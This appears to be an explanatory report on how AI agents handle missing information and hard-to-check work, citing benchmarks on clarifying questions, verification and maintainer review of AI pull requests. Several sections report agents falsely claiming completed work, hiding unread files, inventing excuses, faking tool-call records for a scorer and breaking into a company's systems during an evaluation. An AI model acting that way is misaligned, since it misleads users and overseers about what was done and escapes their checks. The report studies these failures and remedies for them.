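| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 43% |

The size of the initial drop is partly due to how the researchers selected tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could all do when no information was missing, which explains the scores of 100. They also chose half the variants because agents had failed every attempt without the missing information. The recovery is more informative, although another table in the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro a gain of 31 points instead of 26.

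On coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the original tasks. Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in only 11% of runs and its score did not improve, though it had asked in 73% of its MCP-Atlas runs. On simulated office work from TheAgentCompany, no model's score rose by more than about seven points.

Models that asked more questions didn't always ask better ones. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs but gained less per question than any other model. Across the three benchmarks, an AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any. Packing several questions into one was a common fault in all the models.

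When researchers removed information, vague wording such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting the detail, because agents made a confident guess instead of noticing that something was missing.

Agents can adjust how often they ask questions to how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the number of questions fell from 266 to 124. The gain from asking, measured as progress through each task's checkpoints, fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. Sonnet 4.5 dropped more than half its questions but lost only about a third of the benefit, which suggests that it mostly dropped the less valuable ones.

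### When the gaps appear during the work

In a harder test, Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. The gaps were missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions, and an agent would usually discover them only after it had started. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and the researchers discarded tasks that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking questions.

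When given all the information, four models succeeded on 86 to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to find the gaps and ask about them, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 39%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 35%, GPT-5.4 on 17% and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5%. On the coding tasks, success rates fell from 67–85% with all the information to 1–9% when the models had to ask.

Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, while GPT-5.4 resolved only 23%. No model resolved more than 37% in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they always have a plausible default, whereas an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap. Between 25% and 57% of the models' questions were relevant to a real gap.

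Much of the collapse comes from agents having to resolve every gap in a task. With 3.8 gaps per task on average and a 61% chance of resolving each, an agent would resolve them all about 15% of the time. Over three independent attempts, its chance of doing so at least once rises to about 40%, close to Opus 4.6's actual 39%. The match is partly luck, since the same calculation gives about 1% for GPT-5.4, which achieved 17%. Still, an agent that resolves most gaps can fail most tasks even if it is no worse at writing database queries.

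Asking everything at the start didn't work because Opus 4.6 had to explore the database before it knew what to ask. When it had the task description but couldn't inspect the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Even with signs that something was missing, it sometimes went ahead. In 45% of the Opus 4.6 failures that an AI judge classed as alignment failures, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

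### Does training teach agents to guess?

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, often for passing a test. If every training task is fully specified, asking a question can never improve the score. If a task accidentally leaves something out and there is nobody to ask, a guess that is right one time in five earns a fifth of the reward on average, while a question earns nothing. In both cases, the model learns to continue without asking. Trinh and colleagues make a similar criticism of benchmarks, where a lucky guess scores as well as a careful question.

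The explanation is plausible, and Qwen 3 Coder's behavior fits it well. The model kept following the usual SWE-bench routine even when important information was missing, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to add a compulsory question phase for it. But none of these studies tests the cause directly. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on complete tasks and one on tasks with gaps and someone to ask, and compare them.

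The closest evidence is a training experiment by Trinh and colleagues on Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about information that was missing from the task, and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It also received a final reward based on the share of missing information it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and passed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on either database or coding tasks also improved its questions on the other.

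Models can therefore learn to ask, but this doesn't prove that complete tasks had taught them to guess. Another weakness of the experiment is that every task contained gaps, so the model may have partly learned that there is always something to ask about. Testing it on complete tasks too, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did with their models, would show whether it avoids asking questions when nothing is missing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains models more selectively, based on measurements of which missing details affect success and which questions users can answer.

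### How much a question can recover

When the gaps are simple, a better prompt or permission to ask fixes many of the failures, so those failures are weak evidence about agents' ability. A stronger prompt cut Sonnet 4's missed gaps from 44% to 18%, and permission to ask recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss on MCP-Atlas. The failures on HiL-Bench are harder to explain this way, because agents there also had permission to ask. Opus 4.6 reached 43% of its full-information score on database tasks, and GPT-5.4 reached 2% of its full-information score on coding tasks.

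Newer systems do better. On the HiL-Bench leaderboard from Scale Labs, GPT-6 Astra scores 65, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 67 and Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80. All three scores are higher than the best April figures for gaps resolved and for tasks passed with questions, though the leaderboard score may not be the same measure as either. Some of the rise may come from better scaffolds. In a follow-up, Trinh, Luu and colleagues note that the original results used SWE-Agent, an academic scaffold, and that complete products such as Claude Code and Codex have since become available.

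A separate procedure can also decide whether to ask, instead of leaving that to the model. *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. Its method generates a broad set of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, the method beat the alternatives on a combined measure of finding the right questions and avoiding needless ones, for agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini.

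The simulated users in these experiments were probably easier to deal with than real ones, because they replied at once and had the missing information. A sales manager may take days to reply, or may not know how finance counts refunds. The tests also provide little evidence about unstated standards, because an automated experiment needs a definite answer to give the agent. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have a single correct resolution, which rules out most matters of taste. Only the GDPval experiment removed expectations about presentation from the instructions and had experts judge the results, and its agent couldn't ask anyone for clarification.

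## What happens when nothing tells the agent whether it is right?

Even with complete instructions, an agent needs a way to check whether it has followed them. In the clean version of the sales-report job, it changes a line of code, runs the test, sees that the total is still wrong, and changes another line. It can make several mistakes and still hand over a correct report. In the messy version there is no test, so the agent may well submit its first plausible fix.

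### Attempt, check, correct

With a verifier, an agent can work in a loop. It makes an attempt, the verifier shows whether the attempt is right, and the agent corrects it. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right, the attempts are independent, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The chance of finding a right answer within k attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 30%, five attempts raise the chance of success to 83%. Without the verifier, the agent can still produce five answers, but it has little basis for choosing among them. Real agents probably gain less from repetition than this, because a model that misreads the refund records once is likely to misread them again. The formula also leaves out that an error message from a good check can show the agent where to look.

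When a check is slow, the agent can still test its work and revise it, but fewer times. If the sales office can run its report only overnight, an agent that starts on Wednesday with a Friday deadline gets two attempts. When a check takes up someone's time, the agent has to use it sparingly, since the finance manager might look at two drafts but not twenty.

A misleading check does a different kind of damage. Say the verifier accepts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, and the agent stops at the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is:

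pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right 66% of the time. If the verifier accepts 50% of wrong answers, that falls to 44%. Extra attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

Checking that a program runs without crashing can be misleading, because a program with a subtle error can still produce results. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, describes an experiment where 12 models tried to reproduce a study in which two programs debate what digit an image shows. One program argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the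 liar's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate.

### Why some work is hard to check

Tasks can be hard to verify for unrelated reasons that call for different remedies, but people often group these tasks together.

Some checks are possible but expensive. An accountant could rebuild the sales total from the original invoices in two days, and a company that cared enough would pay for it, or could cut the cost by checking a sample.

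Other checks come late. If the agent redesigns the report to help regional managers spot falling sales, nobody will know for months whether it worked. Spending more money won't shorten the wait much. The results will eventually provide some evidence, but prices and staff will have changed by then too, so it will be harder to tell what effect the redesign had.

When people disagree about the standard, more money or time can't settle whether the agent is right. Sales might want to count a refund in the month of the purchase, and finance in the month of the return. An agent can calculate either total correctly, and one department may still consider it wrong until someone with authority chooses which month to use.

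Work can also look uncheckable because the attempts are so bad. The LessWrong essay scored each attempt at the debate study against 14 requirements. Early models were so far from a correct program that a checker could hardly have told their attempts apart. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same requirements separated better ones from worse. On a pass-or-fail basis, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. This was one task with three attempts per model, so it doesn't show that such hidden progress is typical.

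These differences affect what developers can train models to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, another essay, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. The accountant's check takes two days and can't be done for many solutions at once, and people don't agree on what a good solution to the refund dispute is. The essay argues for its "law" without measuring it, so "proportional" shouldn't be taken literally.

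### Guessing a hidden function

In two METR tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", the agent has to work out a hidden function. It can get feedback by probing the function, but each probe uses substantial resources. Kwa and colleagues found that these tasks were among the hardest for models, relative to how long they take people.

As a simplified example, suppose a hidden function turns 1 into 1 and 2 into 4. It might square its input, or it might multiply by three and subtract two. Trying 3 would distinguish these rules, because the first gives 9 and the second gives 7, but trying 1 again would not help. If tries were unlimited, a careless agent could test a hundred inputs. When they are limited, the agent has to keep several explanations in mind, pick the input that best separates them, and judge when it knows enough to stop.

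The researchers picked these two tasks to illustrate a wider weakness. Without clear feedback, models often couldn't tell whether their solutions were correct. But guessing a formula is hard in itself, so the tasks don't show how much of the trouble comes from the effort of probing. The 2026 analysis of newer models also found no clear sign that an easy check helped. Newer agents may be better at devising their own checks, at least on software tasks that a program can score.

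### Stopping too soon

An agent with no check to satisfy must decide for itself when to stop. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 and sorted them by cause. They attributed 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's to premature abandonment, in which the agent gave up partway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer, often before looking at all the relevant code or information.

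Premature abandonment rose from a quarter of failures to a half partly because another kind of failure became rarer. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so only twice. Excluding those runs, premature abandonment explains 8 of GPT-4's 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%). These samples are small, o1 was failing on harder tasks, and both models are long out of date.

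METR's category covers agents that stop early, whether or not they claim to have finished. The user is worse off if the agent also makes a premature completion claim, reporting that a task is finished when parts of it are missing or wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this at length in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

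He found that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left something out and then said it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where an omission would not be obvious. Its final message often listed at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or omitted what it hadn't.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that it could be interrupted at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones and still couldn't be interrupted at those points. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent said it had deliberately kept the old functions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

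Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training, along with something like motivated reasoning, rather than from a deliberate plan to deceive.

This is one expert's experience, and he cautions against generalising from it too quickly. He often gives agents very difficult work that is hard to check and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. In many of his examples, he can't tell how much was misbehaviour and how much was lack of ability. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which he credits mainly to its ability to handle more text at once. He expects later models to improve further.

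### How often agents claim too much

Greenblatt gives no overall rate, but a later benchmark gives one for reviewing collections of files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five such jobs, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The jobs were feasible, and all the files for each job fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The researchers instructed each agent to say how it had scoped its review.

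The researchers then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent or one of its helpers had seen even one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table covers the eight proprietary models, and its last row also includes four open-weight ones. The last three columns divide up the incomplete runs and, because of rounding, don't always add up to 100%.

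| Model | Left a file unread | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
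| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Gemini refused three of the five jobs, so its figures come from only 40 runs. Across all the models, agents wrote 988 reports without admitting to a gap, and at most 366 of those reports (37%) came from agents that had opened every file.

The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened everything. The claim itself didn't cause the extra misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, presumably because they had read less of what mattered. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could send someone to look again.

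The agents could easily have checked their work by comparing the files they had opened with a list of the files in the folder. But an agent gets no automatic message about a file it never opened, as it does when a command fails. Having nothing to prompt a check can evidently do about as much harm as having no way to check.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison. They used an AI judge to classify the agents' reports.

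The rate is lower in customer service. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A run was a "false success" if the agent's last message reported a completed action, such as a refund, but the run failed because the database was not in the required state at the end. Pattern-matching on the last messages labelled 36% of the 1,730 failures as false successes. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

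False successes made up nearly half the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. We'd expect this difference if outside feedback helps prevent false successes, but Advani treats that explanation as a hypothesis because telecoms was the only domain with such a check and produced just 15 false successes.

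In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents use apps for tasks such as shopping and email, then record whether they succeeded. They recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a verdict. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded 3,120 runs with no verdict and two agent designs that always recorded success, so the figure isn't a rate for all failures.

An agent may report success when it is far from finishing the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, and found that between 65% and 88% of their false reports of success came when they had made no measurable progress.

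*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, using GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Of 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it leaves out every false report that the developer believed. The share has been growing, but complaints of all kinds have become less frequent, so other faults may be declining faster.

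Teams of agents have similar problems. The 2025 paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* introduced MAST, a taxonomy that sorts failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types. A language model did the labelling, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists premature termination at 6.2%, missing or incomplete verification at 8.2%, and incorrect verification at 9.1%. These figures are rough because MAST's percentages have changed between revisions, according to *Maat* (2026), a proposal for supervising teams of agents. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs can be hard to spot because they often finish without a clear error signal.

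Developers now track the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or safety reports, released with its Claude 5 models. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

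### What a claim of success is worth

A user who sees only the agent's report needs to know how often such reports are true. Let s be the share of runs that succeed and f the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If agents always report their real successes, the chance that a claim of success is true is:

s ÷ (s + (1 − s)f)

The formula for a misleading check also applies when the agent is its own verifier. On tau2-bench, agents succeeded on 82% of tasks (s) and claimed success on 36% of their failures (f), so about 93% of their success claims were true. If the same agents succeeded on only 30% of harder tasks and f stayed the same, about 55% of those claims would be true. An agent's reports therefore become less trustworthy as the work gets harder, even if it misreports the same share of its failures. Users who learned to trust an agent on easy tasks may not notice the change.

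### Does training reward the appearance of success?

In reinforcement learning, the grader that gives the reward may not see everything. Suppose an agent can do a difficult part of a training task properly 40% of the time, and its failed attempts are obvious and earn nothing. If it leaves that part out without saying so, the grader notices only 30% of the time, so skipping it earns a reward 70% of the time, compared with 40% for attempting it. If an honest admission earns nothing, training will favour skipping the work and not saying so.

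The numbers are invented, but in general an agent benefits from hiding an omission whenever the grader is more likely to miss it than the agent is to do the work. That would make the habit strongest on tasks that are hard both to do and to check, which is where Greenblatt sees it most.

Greenblatt tentatively offers much the same explanation. He also suggests that training may have penalised long runs, or cut off runs that used up the context window, and so taught models to finish early. Opus 4.5 often declared a task complete just before it ran out of context. But running out of context can't explain the overclaiming that Smyth and colleagues measured, because their files fitted in the window.

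Smyth and colleagues consider two ways training could go wrong. In the first, graders can't tell a finished task from a convincing report, so models learn to be convincing. In the second, the training tasks are easy enough that models always do what they claim to have done. Doing the work and claiming to have done it then earn the same rewards, and the difference shows up only when a user sets a harder task. Better graders would help with the first problem, but the second also calls for harder training tasks.

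The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues report that the company blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. This doesn't prove the training failed, because there was no version without this training to compare them with, and admitting that a task is impossible is different from admitting to skipping a file.

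The explanation remains a hypothesis for most models, and Smyth and colleagues did not test it. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that agents lose track of what they have read, because false claims should then be more common when only a few files are missing.

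### Tests written in advance

The most direct remedy is to supply the missing check before the agent starts. Who writes the check matters, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Greenblatt also suspects, with less confidence, that agents avoid testing a whole program end to end and prefer narrow tests they can be sure of passing.

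His asynchronous conversion shows that a useful test must fail until the work is done. The old tests would have passed even if the agent had done nothing. A test that interrupted the program halfway through would have failed until the feature existed. A list of separate requirements, like the 14 for the debate study, also makes it harder to pass off part of a job as the whole.

*Maat* applies the idea to teams of agents. Whenever one agent hands work to another, fixed rules check the work against the original requirements and look for missing fields. The paper calls its match with MAST's failure types conceptual and does not claim to have solved them.

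Tests can only cover what their writer thought of, and maintainers reject some code that passes every test. Tests help least when people disagree about the standard. The sales office can't write a test for the right total until it has decided how to count refunds.

### A second agent as reviewer

If nobody has written a test, another agent can review the work. Greenblatt finds that this helps, especially when he tells the reviewer not to trust the first agent's description. The review works less well if the first agent launches the reviewer, because that agent sometimes gives instructions that make the review more lenient. Reviewers also miss cheating more often if nobody has told them what kind to look for, and misleading write-ups sometimes persuade them that the work is complete.

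Advani tested a simpler kind of reviewer, an AI judge that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Five models, each tried with several prompts, never scored above 0.65. Confident language seems to have misled the judges, which rated runs that ended with a confident claim as more complete, whatever the outcome. The best score came from a judge that had not seen the agent's closing message. Giving judges the full task specification didn't help.

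When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a small statistical classifier trained on labelled runs caught 72% of the false successes, while the best AI judge caught 13%. But half the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its AUROC also dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or vice versa.

These results are weaker evidence against reviewers that can use tools. The judges could only read a record, and most were older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. A reviewer that can open the database can check the agent's claims against it instead of deciding whether the agent sounds believable.

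Adding more agents isn't enough. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to helper agents, the models opened every file in more of their reviews. When a review was still incomplete, they concealed the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. However, the helpers were there to share the work, not to check the final report.

### Asking the agent directly

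Asking an agent about its work takes almost no effort. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. The agent in the asynchronous conversion did the same. Another agent set up some new computers with a script that printed errors, but reported only that the job was done. When he asked later, it said that the script had failed.

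The benchmark figures don't contradict him. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to describe the scope of their review in advance, as part of the job, and did not question them afterwards. The agents might have made many more admissions if asked a pointed question after the work, but nobody has measured this on their tasks.

It is hard to automate asking an agent whether its work is complete. Greenblatt made Opus 4.5 go through a checklist before it could finish, and added a program that kept it working until it stated that it had completed both the task and the checklist. The agent sometimes stated this when it wasn't true. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 invented time limits as an excuse, although it responded much better to a hint from a person. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the overall result worse because the agent spent too long on unproductive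 steps.

He eventually combined shorter checklists, separate reviewers and a planning agent that turned missing work into new tasks. He estimates that measures tailored to his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. The measures slowed the work and depended on his judgement of what was going wrong.

### Checking the system instead of the report

When an agent's job is to change something, a program can check whether the change happened. If the agent says it has issued a refund, the program looks for the refund in the database. Both of Advani's benchmarks score runs by checking the final state like this, and Advani recommends such direct checks when the stakes are high. A file review leaves no final state to inspect, but the record of opened files serves a similar purpose. This record can show that the agent didn't read a file, but not that it understood the files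 it opened.

The agent must also be unable to alter the record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues write that, according to METR's investigation, agents that expected the scorer to read their records experimented with altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

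Even an accurate check of the final state can approve bad work. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues, which found that on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, agents broke the required procedure in between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes, for example by skipping a policy check. A refund that an agent issues without confirming the customer's identity leaves the same database entry as a proper one.

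## Does passing automated tests mean the work can be used?

An agent could pass the sales report's test with a poor repair. It might fix March's total with a line of code that applies only to March, or change a date function that the payroll program also uses. Comparing the output with one correct spreadsheet wouldn't reveal either problem, but someone reading the code would probably notice them.

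Researchers have measured how often this happens in open-source software. Contributors propose each change as a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. The project's history keeps the original problem, a human solution and its tests, so even years later maintainers can judge an agent's solution to the same problem.

### What the tests cover and what maintainers check

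SWE-bench and its human-screened subset, SWE-bench Verified, draw on these histories. Each problem pairs a resolved issue with the pull request that resolved it, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair. An automated grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

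- Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once someone has fixed the issue.
- Regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that other features still work.

The agent must pass every test in both sets. Two repairs that behave the same way get the same score, even if one adds 40 lines to do what an existing function already does.

A maintainer also reads the code. Mature projects expect a change to include tests, so that the same bug can't return unnoticed, and documentation for anything users will see. The code should follow the project's formatting and naming rules, some of which a program called a linter can check. The change should also leave unrelated files alone and be readable enough for others to maintain.

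### Fifteen submissions and no merges

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test results with holistic review, a person's judgement of whether the work as a whole is good enough to use. It used 18 issues from METR's trial of how AI tools affect experienced developers' speed. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The researchers read all the issues and believed that none required private knowledge.

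Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, passed the original authors' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. It then reviewed one randomly chosen submission for each of 15 issues, and none could be merged without changes.

METR gives the faults as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests | Submissions that passed the tests |
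|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as long-winded or fragile code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

All 15 submissions were rejected, and each had at least three of the five faults. Only four of them (27%) had passed the tests, so the fair comparison with the zero acceptance rate is 27%, not 38%, and the evidence that tests overstate usefulness comes from those four. The 15 rejections also don't prove that the agent could never succeed. If one submission in six were good enough, a sample of 15 would still contain none about 6% of the time.

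One task was to cut text at given positions without splitting an emoji. The agent's function did the same thing as the human's, but it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and didn't use the library's existing function for counting characters. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that someone could bring it up to standard in 15 minutes.

Some of these faults probably come from unstated standards. The agent was never asked to write documentation, and the only tests it was asked to include were those it had used to check its work. A human contributor would learn the other standards from neighbouring files, which the agent could also read. The agent was told to run any linting steps, however, and 11 of the 15 submissions still had linting errors.

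The reviewers also had to judge some borderline cases. In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had been given, while the human's returned nothing. The issue didn't make clear which was right, and the tests didn't cover the difference. METR did not count it as a fault in the core function.

### How much time a flawed submission saves

A submission that nobody can merge may still save time if repairing it is quicker than starting again. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 mergeable. The original authors took an average of 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, to do the work themselves. If b is the time spent briefing the agent and r the time spent reviewing its work, the saving in minutes is:

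78 − 42 − b − r = 36 − b − r

Suppose the briefing takes 10 minutes and the review takes 15. The developer then saves 11 minutes. If the two together take more than 36 minutes, the developer would have spent less time working alone.

The average includes both submissions that passed the tests and submissions that failed them. METR put the repair time at 26 minutes for the four that passed, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. Assuming the same 25 minutes of briefing and review, a passing submission saves 27 minutes and a failing one saves five. Submissions that passed the tests therefore needed less repair, but none was ready to merge.

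METR calls its repair-time estimates very rough and subjective. Its researchers made them by comparing each submission with the human solution, and nobody carried out the repairs. The 78-minute average covers all 18 issues and the 42-minute average covers only 15, so leaving out three issues could explain some of the difference. Actual repairs might also take longer than METR estimated, because developers need time to understand someone else's approach, or less time if they send the agent a list of faults to fix.

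METR adds that both projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually high standards. An agent might do better in a small project with few rules about tests and documentation, or with a more capable scaffold.

### Asking the maintainers themselves

METR (2026) published a larger study in March that fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI pull requests for issues in SWE-bench Verified. These came from five models released between 2024 and September 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human pull requests that their projects had merged. METR did not tell them which pull requests were human, though they may have recognised some old changes or guessed from the style.

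The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests. Standards may have changed since the projects merged them, and reviewers disagree about what is good enough. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's work, its adjusted score would be:

34 ÷ 68 = 50%

METR counted work that failed the automated tests as rejected. On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from maintainers, and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. These gaps imply that about 58% of submissions passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the submissions that passed.

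METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from 47 pull requests. The usual formula for a sample of that size gives a plausible range of 55% to 81% for the true rate. The gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, so its size is less certain than it looks, but it stays above zero.

The adjustment also assumes that maintainers judge human and AI code equally strictly. If they recognised some of the human changes and were more lenient with them, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide. But METR's instructions favoured the agents by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study. The changes in that study were also much larger, averaging more than 500 lines compared with about 17 here. Both differences help explain why maintainers accepted a fair share of the work in 2026 when METR's own reviewers had accepted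 none in 2025.

Maintainers rejected some submissions mainly for poor code quality, some for breaking other code, and some for not properly fixing the issue even though they passed the tests. Earlier researchers had also found patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one manual analysis in which 12.75% of an early agent's patches were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

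Maintainers' reasons for rejecting work varied by model. The share they accepted barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many submissions that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on Opus 4 in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. The gap between passing tests and being accepted also depended on the project, ranging from 18 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

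METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a large amount, but the figures are unstable because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length. Acceptance by maintainers also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, although METR considers the evidence for this weak.

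The study measures how far a benchmark score overstates what an agent delivers unaided on its first try. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. The results don't show that agents can't meet maintainers' standards, and METR says explicitly that it is not claiming a fundamental limit. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems with quality and project standards.

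### Correct work that fails the tests

Automated tests can also fail work that is correct. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, with three experts reviewing each problem. They filtered out 68.3% of the sample, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026).

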